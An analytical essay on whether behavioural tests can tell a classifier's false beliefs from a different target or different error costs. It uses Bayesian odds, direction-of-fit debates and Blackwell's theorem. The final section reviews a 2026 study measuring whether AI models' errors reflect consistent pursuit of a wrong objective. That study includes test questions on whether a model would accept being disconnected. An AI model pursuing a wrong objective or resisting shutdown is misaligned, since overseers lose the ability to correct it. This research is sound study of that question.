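# Separating a classifier's beliefs from its values: what behavioural tests can and cannot show

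## The cat classifier and the two explanations of a wrong answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, or a score for each of several labels. MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news story from December 2021, lists medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, security and gaming among the uses, along with an app that checks whether something is a hot dog. All such programs make errors, and it is usually obvious what counts as an error. For example, if someone photographs a hot dog and the app returns "no", the app is wrong.

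This is only obvious to someone who knows what the program is for. Suppose a tester has only the program and a stack of pictures, puts in a picture of a cat, and gets "no". The program may be a cat detector that misclassified the picture or a dog detector that classified it correctly, and the output is the same either way. In decision theory's terms, the cat detector has a false belief, while the dog detector has a true belief and different values.

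In *Mati_Roy's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, Mati_Roy began with the more general question of what "fundamental values" are and how to separate them from beliefs, for instance in a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text). As a simpler case, Mati_Roy asked whether there is a meaningful sense in which a cat classifier values classifying cats, even though it sometimes fails. In another post on the same page, Mati_Roy complained that people use "disagree" both for having different beliefs and for having different values, and one reader proposed keeping "disagree" for beliefs and using "dislike" for values. People can be asked which they meant, but a cat classifier can't, because it only outputs "yes" or "no".

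A commenter replied with two claims. The first is that a cat classifier's beliefs can't be separated from its values, because it wants to call something a cat if and only if it believes the thing is a cat. Wanting and believing are then perfectly correlated, so no test could tell them apart.

This is right, but trivially so, because the claim fixes in advance what the classifier wants. Anyone who already knows that the classifier says "yes" exactly when it believes "cat" can infer the belief from the answer, and a test has nothing more to find out about what it wants. The claim also doesn't solve the original puzzle of how something can value classifying cats and still fail at it. If a system's aim concerned only its own beliefs, every "yes" that followed a belief in a cat would meet that aim, whatever was in the picture. The system can fail by its own standard only if its aim is about whether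 the picture contains a cat.

The commenter's other claim doesn't assume that the classifier's aim is known. If the classifier returns "no" for an image of a cat, it could be a dog classifier that correctly believes the image contains no dog, or a cat classifier that mistakenly believes it contains no cat. The commenter proposed showing it the same subject again, at higher resolution or from another angle. A cat classifier would probably change its answer to "yes", while a dog classifier would probably stay with "no". In the commenter's words, "Beliefs react to such changes in evidence, while values don't." The commenter explicitly assumes that mistakes are random and somewhat unlikely, so they tend to disappear when the evidence improves.

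Mati_Roy replied that the impossibility seems to hold for every system we can observe only from the outside, citing a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. The exchange therefore includes both a practical test and a reason to doubt that any such test can work in general. Knowing what a classifier is made of, and having a more exact model than "wants" and "believes", helps us see how far the two conflict.

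### How training makes a classifier

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The usual kind of classifier, a neural network, combines those numbers with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, through many rounds of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The result is a score. For a yes-or-no classifier, this can be a single number between 0 and 1, which a cut-off turns into an answer. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, so the scores are useless.

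Training requires labelled pictures. The builders of ImageNet, one of the best-known collections, started from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, they ran its synonyms through several image search engines, sometimes adding the name of the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and sometimes translating the query into other languages. The query determined the label a picture would carry if it entered the collection. Paid annotators then checked whether the picture contained the thing in question. The label "whippet" therefore means that a search engine returned the picture for a certain query and that some people agreed it showed a whippet, which is good but indirect evidence that it does.

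The second ingredient is a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the classifier's score and the correct label into one number, with larger numbers for worse scores. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is the logarithmic loss. If the label is "cat" and the score for "cat" is *s*, the loss is −ln *s*; if the label is "not cat", the loss is −ln(1 − *s*). For a picture labelled "cat", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident errors produce large losses. The training program computes the loss on a batch of pictures, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on batch after batch, many thousands of times.

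This procedure gives the program pictures, labels and a loss to reduce, but not the concept of a cat. Using any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label will lower the loss, whether or not a person would recognise it as part of a cat. Strictly, the phrase "cat classifier" describes the labels, or what the people who supplied them hoped the program would learn.

There is evidence that the gap matters in practice. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that neural networks with high test scores could stay highly accurate even without the features that make a picture meaningful to a person. They say that a classifier has overinterpreted its input when it gives a confident answer with no such features to support it. According to the MIT story, ordinary testing does not catch this because the odd signals are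 valid in the datasets. If a background texture goes with cats in the training pictures, it probably goes with cats in the test pictures too, since both come from the same collection, and a classifier that relies on the texture will score well on both.

Carter and colleagues showed that the classifier's answers do not depend on the features that people would use. The classifier may have a different target, the texture instead of the cat, or it may be aimed at cats and badly wrong about what counts as evidence for one. The finding does not establish whether the wrong answers come from the classifier's beliefs or its values.

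### Belief, target and error cost

Decision theory has a standard way of separating beliefs from values. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a recorded conversation, one speaker says that part of a person's head is full of beliefs about the world, another part is full of priorities or utilities, and the person combines them to produce actions. The speaker calls this "a reasonable approximation". That seems about right for people, and it makes sense to treat it as an approximation for a classifier too.

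The input, *x*, is a picture. The classifier's target is the property its "yes" is about, such as being a cat. Its belief, *q*(*x*), is the probability it gives to a state of the world after seeing the input, in this case that the target is present. Its error cost, *k*, is how bad a false "yes" is for the classifier relative to a false "no". With *k* = 1 the two errors are equally bad, and with *k* = 9 a false "yes" is nine times as bad.

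These pieces determine an answer. Let a false "no" cost 1, a false "yes" cost *k*, and a correct answer nothing. Saying "yes" is an error only if the target is absent, which has probability 1 − *q*(*x*), so the expected cost of "yes" is *k*(1 − *q*(*x*)). Saying "no" is an error only if the target is present, so its expected cost is *q*(*x*). "Yes" is at least as cheap when *k*(1 − *q*(*x*)) ≤ *q*(*x*), and rearranging gives the rule:

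say "yes" if *q*(*x*) ≥ *c*, where *c* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

The number *c* is the threshold. It is 0.5 if a false "yes" and a false "no" are equally bad, 0.9 if a false "yes" is nine times as bad, and 0.1 if a false "no" is nine times as bad.

The everyday word "values" covers both a classifier's target and the weight it gives to each kind of error, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, two classifiers might differ only in target. One detects cats and the other detects dogs, but both are highly accurate and have a threshold of 0.5. Given a sharp daylight photograph of a spaniel, the cat classifier returns "no" and the dog classifier returns "yes". An even clearer photograph would not change either answer.

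Suppose two households have the same electronic cat flap but worry about different errors. A camera views whatever is outside, and the flap opens if the probability that it is a cat reaches a set threshold. The first household has raccoons in the garden, and wrongly opening the flap would let one into the kitchen, so the owners set the threshold at 0.9. The second has no raccoons but very cold winters, so its owners mostly fear shutting out the cat and set the threshold at 0.1. The flaps have the same target and the same belief about any given picture. Both open for a cat in full view and stay shut for a garden chair. They behave differently only on doubtful pictures, such as a dark shape at dusk to which both give a probability of 0.6.

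Differences in target and differences in error cost need different tests. To find a target, the tester should vary the kind of subject and keep the pictures clear. To find an error cost, the tester should keep the kind of subject fixed, vary how clear it is, and note where the answer switches. But the switching point reveals the threshold only if the tester already knows what the classifier believed at that point.

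At this stage, "belief" and "value" are parts of a model that fits the answers, and using them makes no claim about an inner life. Saying that the cat flap believes "cat" to degree 0.6 means that setting *q*(*x*) to 0.6, together with a target and a threshold, reproduces what the flap does. The program may or may not contain a quantity that corresponds to that 0.6. The model also doesn't show whether the flap cares about raccoons, since the threshold reflects its owners' concern about them.

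### Where a wrong "no" can come from

The picture shows a cat and the program answers "no". The tester, who thinks of the program as a cat classifier with an ordinary threshold, calls the answer wrong. At least three settings of the model produce that answer. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Source of the "no" | Target | Belief that the target is present | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
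| False belief | cat | 0.2 | 0.5 | no |
| Different target | dog | 0.03 | 0.5 | no |
| Different error costs | cat | 0.7 | 0.9 | no |

The LessWrong exchange discussed false beliefs and different targets, but did not consider that a classifier may treat some errors as worse than others. The cautious classifier in the last row does this, and it fits neither of the commenter's descriptions, because its target is cats and it does not believe that the cat is absent. It puts the probability of a cat at 70% but still returns "no", as it should given how much more weight it gives to false positives than to misses. A tester who saw only the answer and concluded that it had failed to recognise the cat would be wrong.

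The term "false belief" also needs care when beliefs are probabilities. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.2 to a cat in plain view has a false belief in any ordinary sense, but 0.2 may be the right probability for a grey blur. If twenty in every hundred such blurs are cats, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will answer "no" to all hundred and be wrong about twenty, without mishandling the evidence. Those errors come from the poor quality of the picture, and a better picture might prevent them.

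Both sources can also contribute to the same error. Suppose the evidence in a picture warrants a belief of 0.8 that it shows a cat, but the classifier's belief is only 0.6 and its threshold is 0.7, so it returns "no". Either correcting the belief or lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have produced a "yes", so we can't single out one of them as the cause. It is also possible that the tester is wrong and the animal is a fox cub.

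Several questions follow. If a sharper picture turns the "no" into a "yes", how strongly does that favour a mistaken cat classifier over a dog classifier, and can it tell a mistaken cat classifier from a merely cautious one? What happens when the mistake recurs from every angle? A classifier that says "yes" to foxes in poor light may be confusing them with cats, or its target may include both, and it is unclear what would make one of those descriptions correct. Low belief with a low threshold can give the same answers as high belief with a high one, so the tester needs independent evidence about either the belief or the costs. A trained classifier's output score seems a natural measure of the belief, if it can be trusted. Two targets might also coincide on every picture anyone has tried. Finally, the model assumes that the answer follows from the belief and the costs by the rule above. How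 much of the rest still holds if a classifier can break that rule?

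## Testing a wrong answer with better evidence

The LessWrong commenter proposed following a "no" with a better or different picture of the same cat, which we call the better-evidence test. If the answer changes to "yes", that would suggest the system is a cat classifier that made a mistake. A second "no" would suggest that its target is something other than cats.

### The premises

The argument needs three assumptions:

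1. Beliefs respond to evidence and targets do not.
2. Mistakes are uncommon, so a cat classifier answers "yes" to most pictures of cats.
3. Mistakes are independent between views, so a cat classifier that has missed a cat once is no more likely than usual to miss it again.

If a cat classifier often answered "no" to cats by mistake, a repeated "no" would not be unusual. A second picture would also mostly reproduce the first result if the classifier's mistakes recurred across different views of the same cat.

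The decision rule from the previous section partly supports the claim about beliefs and targets. In "say 'yes' if *q*(*x*) ≥ *c*", the picture *x* appears only in the belief *q*(*x*). The classifier's target and threshold stay the same for every picture. So if the answer changes from one picture to the next, the belief must have crossed the threshold.

However, a dog classifier has beliefs too, and they also respond to evidence. It might give a probability of 0.03 that a murky picture of a cat shows a dog, and a probability of 0.001 once the picture is sharp. Its belief has changed and its answer hasn't, because clearer evidence of a cat pushes a belief about dogs further from "yes". What the tester observes is therefore the direction in which better evidence pushes the answer, and this depends on the target. (It also depends on the target being something like an animal. If the target is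 an appearance, such as two visible eyes, a new angle can change the correct answer.)

For the same reason, the test can't tell a mistaken cat classifier from a cautious one. In the previous section's example, the mistaken classifier had a belief of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, and the cautious one had a belief of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.9. If a sharper picture raises both beliefs to 0.97, both answers change from "no" to "yes". The change is good evidence that both answers depend on whether the picture shows a cat, but it doesn't show whether the original "no" came from a false belief or a high threshold.

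### Direction of fit

Philosophers have long distinguished beliefs, which give way to evidence, from desires, which do not. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes down "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

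Anscombe compared a record with an intention or an order. Later philosophers extended the contrast to beliefs and desires. On this view, a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is a state that the world may or may not come to match. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to replace this metaphor of matching with a difference in what the two states do. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive the same perception, and it disposes the person to make *p* true. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it on seeing an empty shelf, while someone who wants milk in the fridge still wants it and goes to the shop.

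On Smith's account, we can test a state by introducing a contrary perception and seeing whether the state survives. This is very close to the better-evidence test, which would have a firm basis if the account were right as a definition.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argued that Smith's account is wrong in both directions. Some beliefs survive contrary perceptions. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. In another of their examples, Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure even though he agrees that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would shake him. Smith's account apparently implies that Fred and Jim don't believe these things, which is hard to accept.

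Some desires, though, disappear when the facts go against them. Sobel and Copp's example is Sue, who supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are doing well. Once she sees them losing, she stops wanting them to win, just as she would drop a belief that they were going to win.

One possible reply is that Sue has a deeper, more stable desire to support whichever team wins. Many desires work like this. Someone who wants to eat at a certain restaurant because of its fish will lose interest on learning that it no longer serves fish, and the natural explanation is that their belief changed while their desire for fish did not. The premise would then hold only for desires that don't depend on beliefs about means, which are roughly the "fundamental values" that Mati_Roy asked about. Sobel and Copp answer that this reply doesn't deal with Sue's case. Even if she has the deeper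 desire, she can satisfy it only by really wanting a particular team to win, and she loses that desire.

Smith had suggested, for some other awkward cases, that a desire might show up in betting behaviour, because someone who wants *p* will pay for a lottery ticket with *p* as the prize. Sobel and Copp concluded that this wouldn't help with Sue. She wants her team to beat its opponents in a contest, and a "win" awarded by lottery wouldn't satisfy that desire.

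Their more general objection concerns the perception that is supposed to remove the belief. If it amounts to a belief that not-*p*, Smith's account is circular, because it explains belief in terms of belief. If it is a mere appearance, the person can dismiss it, as the driver dismisses the puddles. Requiring the person to treat the appearance as evidence doesn't help, because treating something as evidence already means having a belief about it.

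Defenders of evidence-responsiveness can reply in two ways. One is to keep it as a condition on belief and accept the consequences. On the position Helton describes in *The Revisability View of Belief*, a mental state that does not respond appropriately to evidence is not a belief. The other is to adopt a weaker condition. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, requires only that a believer have the capacity to update rationally on evidence bearing on the belief. This looks like the better reply to the case of Fred, since a person can have a capacity and fail to use it.

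The other option is to make the difference normative, a matter of what beliefs and desires give us reason to do rather than what they cause. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, took this route after criticising Smith's analysis and a rival one by Lloyd Humberstone. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire: a state is a desire that *P* if, should *P* be false, the state gives its holder a subjective reason to make *P* true. Fair-weather support is no problem for this definition, because Sue has such a reason for as long as she supports the team. Sobel and Copp had objected that earlier normative accounts get the explanation backwards, since a state is subject to the norms of belief because it is a belief.

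Whoever is right about that, a normative account is little help to the tester, who can see what a classifier does but has no independent way to know what it ought to do. Helton's condition would also make the test too easy to pass. If a "no" that never changes in response to evidence can't express a false belief, then a cat classifier that misses the same cat from every angle isn't mistaken about it, and we would be excluding the awkward case by definition.

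Fred and Sue are counterexamples to a definition of beliefs and desires, but the test doesn't depend on that definition. It only requires that cat classifiers answer "yes" to clear pictures of cats more often than dog classifiers do. A few beliefs that persist despite clear evidence make the test less informative, but it is still useful.

A trained classifier is also simpler than Fred or Sue. If its parameters stay fixed during the test, it classifies the second picture with no memory of the first. So if it gets the second picture wrong too, the new pixels must have produced the same error, because it has no earlier belief to carry over. The second picture also can't change the classifier's target the way bad results change Sue's loyalties. A system that kept learning during the test might behave more like Sue.

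The mirage example does apply to classifiers. The driver ignores the shimmer because she has learned from experience that it isn't a sign of water. A classifier may likewise ignore the extra detail in a sharp picture if that detail did nothing to lower its loss during training. The picture would then be better evidence only for the tester. Whether a picture counts as evidence for the classifier depends on what it has learned about how cats look, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

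### How much each answer is worth

Suppose a cat classifier answers "no" to a picture of a cat with probability 0.10, and a dog classifier does so with probability 0.95. The dog classifier mistakes the other 5% of cats for dogs. These figures are invented to show how the inference works.

To compare two hypotheses with Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds before an observation by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. The result is the odds after the observation. A "no" has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, so it favours the dog classifier by 9.5 to 1. A second "no", if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, to about 90 to 1.

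A "yes" on the second view is stronger evidence than a "no", because it favours the cat classifier by 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. But the first answer counted against the cat classifier by 9.5 to 1, so together the two answers favour it by only about 1.9 to 1 (18/9.5). The table gives the odds from two starting points.

| Answers to pictures of one cat | Probability from a cat classifier | Probability from a dog classifier | Odds if both targets were equally likely at first | Odds if "cat" was favoured 99 to 1 at first |
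|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 to 1 for dog | 10.4 to 1 for cat |
| no, yes | 0.09 | 0.0475 | 1.9 to 1 for cat | 188 to 1 for cat |
| no, no | 0.01 | 0.9025 | 90 to 1 for dog | 1.1 to 1 for cat |
| no, no, no | 0.001 | 0.857 | 857 to 1 for dog | 8.7 to 1 for dog |

The commenter's reading of a changed answer is correct, but "no, yes" is surprisingly weak evidence. A tester who started at even odds should now be only about 65% confident that the classifier is looking for cats. Either classifier is unlikely to give this pair of answers. The cat classifier has to get the first picture wrong, and the dog classifier has to get the second one wrong, which isn't much less likely.

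Few testers would start from even odds, where a repeated "no" looks decisive. Someone who trained the classifier on pictures labelled "cat" and "not cat" has good reason to think that it isn't looking for dogs. Odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "cat" allow for a mixed-up file or a program that prints its two answers the wrong way round. After two "no" answers, those odds fall to 1.1 to 1, so "cat" is still slightly more likely.

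Suppose there are 10,000 classifiers, of which 9,900 target cats and 100 target dogs. About 99 of the cat classifiers will answer "no" to both pictures, and so will about 90 of the dog classifiers. A tester who always concluded from two "no" answers that the classifier targets dogs would be wrong slightly more often than right. A third "no" would make a dog classifier clearly more likely than a cat classifier.

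Starting from the training labels has two drawbacks. A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs, so a tester who relies on the labels is no longer running a purely behavioural test. The labels also support "cat" over "dog" much better than they support "cat" over some pattern that accompanied cats in the training pictures. Carter and colleagues found that networks can score well without the features people would use, so odds of 99 to 1 against every such pattern would be far too confident.

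The test can establish much more if the second picture is clearer than the first. So far both have had the same error rates. Suppose instead that the second is sharp enough for a cat classifier to miss only 2% of cats and for a dog classifier to mistake only 1% of them for dogs. A "yes" now favours the cat classifier by 98 to 1, and the odds after "no, yes" rise from 1.9 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A "no" favours the dog classifier by 49.5 to 1. After "no, no", the combined evidence favours the dog classifier by 470 to 1, enough to put it ahead by almost 5 to 1 even if the starting odds were 99 to 1 for the cat classifier.

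All of these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If a cat classifier tends to miss the same cat repeatedly, its second "no" is much weaker evidence that there is no cat.

### What makes evidence better

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell defined exactly what it means for one piece of evidence, such as a sharp picture, to be better than another, such as a blurred one. He built on a comparison proposed by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. For Blackwell, an experiment is a set of probability distributions over possible observations, one for each hypothesis. Looking at a photograph to find out whether an animal is a cat is an experiment in this sense, because some appearances are likely if it is a cat and others are likely if it isn't.

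A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a loss for each action under each hypothesis. A decision rule picks an action for each observation from an experiment, and it has an expected loss under each hypothesis. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, any combination of expected losses attainable with B is also attainable with A. Because the definition covers every decision problem, it doesn't depend on the losses any particular person assigns to errors.

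Under a second definition, which is easier to picture, A is sufficient for B if someone who has seen A's result could imitate B's result by adding random noise, without knowing which hypothesis is true. A is then at least as useful as B, because any rule for B can be applied to the imitation.

The converse, that a more informative experiment can always imitate a less informative one, is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two hypotheses and left the general question open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

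The commenter's two suggestions, higher resolution and another angle, differ in this respect. A computer can make a low-resolution picture from a high-resolution one by averaging neighbouring pixels, so the high-resolution version of a photograph is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. A picture from another angle may not be. A picture from behind may show a tail but lose the face visible in the first picture, so neither can be generated from the other. Both pictures together are at least as informative as either alone, but that doesn't help a classifier that takes one picture at a time.

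Better evidence in this sense is good for a Bayesian, meaning someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result in terms of utility, calling one signal at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker can expect at least as much utility with it. Pruss (2025) discusses the corresponding comparison for accuracy, using proper scoring rules for probabilities, which give people no incentive to misreport their beliefs. The logarithmic loss from the previous section is one of these rules.

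The guarantee holds on average but not in every case, as a small example shows. Suppose half of the animals in a collection are cats. In a sharp picture, 90% of the cats look like cats, and so do 10% of the other animals. In a blurred picture, the figures are 70% and 30%. The blurred picture is a noisy version of the sharp one, because reversing the sharp picture's verdict at random a quarter of the time gives a verdict that is right in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases, the same as the blurred picture.

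A Bayesian who sees the blurred picture ends up with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3 that the animal is a cat. With the sharp picture, the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both pairs average to the starting value of 0.5, but the sharp picture spreads the probabilities further apart, as more informative evidence does in general.

The average logarithmic loss falls from 0.61 with blurred pictures to 0.33 with sharp ones. But one cat in ten doesn't look like a cat even in the sharp picture, perhaps because it is hairless or curled up. The Bayesian gives that cat a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.3, whereas the worst result from a blurred picture is a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 1.2. The better evidence has made the Bayesian more confident of something false, without any error in reasoning. A cat classifier could therefore make no error in interpreting a sharp picture of a cat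 and still confidently answer "no".

The example also shows a tension between getting better evidence and getting independent evidence. The Bayesian misses 300 of 1,000 cats in the blurred pictures. If each blurred picture is made from the sharp picture of the same cat, the sharp pictures correct 225 of these errors and leave 75. So the Bayesian has a 25% chance of missing a cat in the sharp picture if it missed that cat in the blurred one, compared with 10% for cats in general. Higher resolution guarantees better evidence, but a tester who wants independent mistakes is more likely to get them from a different angle, where the evidence may not be better.

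Blackwell's result also assumes someone who knows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis and makes the best use of it. A trained classifier applies whatever its parameters compute, so the result may not hold for it. If the classifier handles sharp pictures badly, it may make more errors on them even though they would be more informative for a Bayesian.

### Showing a dog instead

A more obvious way to test whether something is a dog classifier is to show it a dog. Assume, mirroring the earlier figures, that a dog classifier answers "yes" to a dog with probability 0.90 and that a cat classifier does so by mistake with probability 0.05. A "yes" then favours the dog classifier by 18 to 1. Combining this with the original "no" to the cat gives odds of 171 to 1, almost twice the 90 to 1 that a second "no" to the cat would give. A "no" to the dog favours the cat classifier by 9.5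 to 1, which cancels the first answer and returns the tester to even odds.

Blackwell's ordering can also compare these tests, because the tester is running an experiment too. The hypotheses are now the classifier's possible targets, and the observation is "yes" or "no". With two hypotheses and two outcomes, the comparison starts from even odds and uses the probability of one hypothesis after each outcome. One experiment is at least as informative as another if the lower of its two probabilities is at least as low and the higher is at least as high.

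For a second view of the cat with the original error rates, the probability that the classifier is looking for cats is 0.095 after a "no" and 0.947 after a "yes". With the much sharper picture, the probabilities are 0.020 and 0.990. These are more extreme at both ends, so the sharper picture is better whatever the tester plans to do with the result. For the picture of a dog, the probabilities are 0.053 after a "yes" and 0.905 after a "no". Both are lower than for the ordinary second view, so the dog is better for a tester who needs to be very sure before rejecting "cat" but worse for one who needs to be very sure before accepting it.

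The main weakness of showing a dog is that the tester first has to guess that the classifier might be looking for dogs. If it is looking for horses, it will probably answer "no" to the dog, as a cat classifier would, so the answer won't distinguish the two. The tester would have to try horses, foxes, hot dogs and anything else they could think of, and might never reach the right one.

The tester can use a second view of the cat without first guessing what the classifier's target is. If the target is dogs, horses, hot dogs or anything else that excludes this cat, the classifier should output "no" again, so a "yes" is evidence against all of these targets at once. A repeated "no" suggests that cats are not the target but doesn't show what is. To find the actual target, the tester still has to choose inputs that separate the remaining candidates.

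Having many candidates also makes it harder to rank tests. Blackwell describes a yes-or-no experiment on three hypotheses in which "yes" has a probability of 0, ½ and 1 respectively. It outranks another yes-or-no experiment only if the other's middle probability is exactly halfway between its first and last, even though it seems very informative. It therefore outranks an experiment with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, but one with 0.30, 0.41 and 0.50 can't be ranked against it, despite being nearly useless. A tester with three or more possible targets should rarely expect one test to be best for every purpose.

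Showing the classifier a dog has one advantage that doesn't depend on these numbers. A cat classifier might miss a particular cat from every angle because of some feature, such as having no fur, in which case a second or third "no" would tell the tester very little. But that feature wouldn't cause it to answer "yes" to a dog. A "yes" to the dog would therefore be evidence for a different target, and a recurring mistake about the cat couldn't explain it away.

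## Mistakes that better evidence does not remove

The odds of 90 to 1 after two "no" answers came from multiplying 9.5 by itself. This is correct only if a cat classifier that has missed a cat once is no more likely than usual to miss it again, and there is little reason to assume this. If it missed the cat because the cat has no fur, the next picture of it won't show any fur either.

Suppose a cat classifier still misses 10% of cats in a first picture, but if it misses a cat, it misses the same cat in the next picture with probability 0.8. A dog classifier answers "no" 95% of the time, as before. The second "no" multiplies the odds in favour of the dog classifier by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, instead of 9.5. Together the two answers favour the dog classifier by about 11 to 1. A tester who started at 99 to 1 in favour of "cat" should still favour it by almost 9 to 1, whereas the calculation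 that treated the answers as independent left the two targets nearly level.

Repeated errors also change the meaning of a switch to "yes". After a miss, the cat classifier now corrects itself only 20% of the time, while the dog classifier mistakes the cat for a dog 5% of the time. A "yes" on the second picture therefore favours the cat classifier by 4 to 1 instead of 18 to 1, which doesn't outweigh the original "no". So "no, yes" favours the dog classifier, contrary to the LessWrong commenter's reading. But this assumes that only the cat classifier repeats its errors. If the dog classifier also repeats 80% of its errors, it will rarely get the first picture right and the second wrong, so "no, yes" favours the cat classifier again.

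| Answers to pictures of one cat | Independent errors | Only the cat classifier repeats errors | Both classifiers repeat errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 90 to 1 for dog | 11 to 1 for dog | 12 to 1 for dog |
| no, yes | 1.9 to 1 for cat | 2.4 to 1 for dog | 2 to 1 for cat |

More pictures of the same cat may not help. Suppose a cat classifier misses 8% of cats in every picture of them, and misses each other cat in about 2% of its pictures, which gives roughly the error rates above. The classifier then has at least an 8% chance of answering "no" to every picture of a given cat, however many the tester takes, so an unbroken run of "no" answers can never favour the dog classifier by more than 12.5 to 1.

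### Bias and variance

Statisticians call the part of an error that stays the same from one occasion to the next "bias", and the part that changes "variance". Suppose the correct score for any picture of a certain cat is 1, and we collect a classifier's scores for many such pictures. The average squared error is the squared bias (the squared difference between the average score and 1) plus the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their average).

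Suppose the correct score for every picture of the cat is 1. A classifier that scores every picture 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.64, all of it from bias. Another classifier that scores 64% of the pictures 0 and the rest 1 has the same average squared error, but its average score is 0.36, so the squared bias is 0.41 and the variance is 0.23. Averaging scores over many pictures would bring the second classifier's error down towards 0.41 but would not reduce the first classifier's error.

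If a classifier only outputs 0 or 1, bias and variance are directly related to the better-evidence test. Let *p* be the fraction of pictures of a particular cat in which the classifier misses it. The squared bias for that cat is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*. Over many cats, the squared bias's share of the error is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. This is also the probability that the classifier misses a cat in a second picture, given that it missed the same cat in the first. So if that probability is 0.8, the error is 80% squared bias and 20% variance.

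Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what changes between occasions. A classifier with fixed parameters gives the same picture the same score every time, so any error it makes on repeated presentations of one picture of a cat is entirely bias. The same error may be mostly variance if the occasions are different pictures of that cat.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They measured error-incoherence, their term for the share of total error that is variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent.

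The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all models that can write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question with ten random sets of example questions, one set at a time, and collected three answers per set.

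For multiple-choice questions, their main measure replaces squared error with the logarithmic loss:

error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

Here *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the set of probabilities in one sampled answer, and *f̄* is the geometric mean of *f* over all the samples, rescaled to sum to 1. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Versions based on squared error gave similar results.

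The variance share rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. This could be partly because hard questions lead to long reasoning, and the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because when Hägele and colleagues split answers to the same question at the median reasoning length, the longer answers had a much higher variance share and about the same accuracy.

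Model size had a less uniform effect. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. On easy questions, larger models had a lower variance share. On the hardest questions, the share tended to rise with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on hard questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not.

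### Does bias mean a wrong goal?

A tester cannot distinguish false beliefs from different targets by measuring how consistent a model's errors are, because a stable false belief also produces bias. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry may choose the same wrong option thirty times while aiming at the correct answer. Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective", but for a science exam, a false belief seems the more natural explanation.

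Their discussion is compatible with this. They divide bias into a model's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and the one its designers intended. They think the gap was negligible in their tasks, so nearly all the bias they measured was departure from the training objective. Either a false belief or a different target could have caused that departure.

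Other critics focused on the variance. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper moves between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning of the word, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. I agree, and would add that this complaint applies to bias too. A high variance share doesn't rule out a different target either. If a dog classifier gives inconsistent answers on blurred pictures, a tester who scores it as a cat classifier will see inconsistent errors, even though its target is still dogs.

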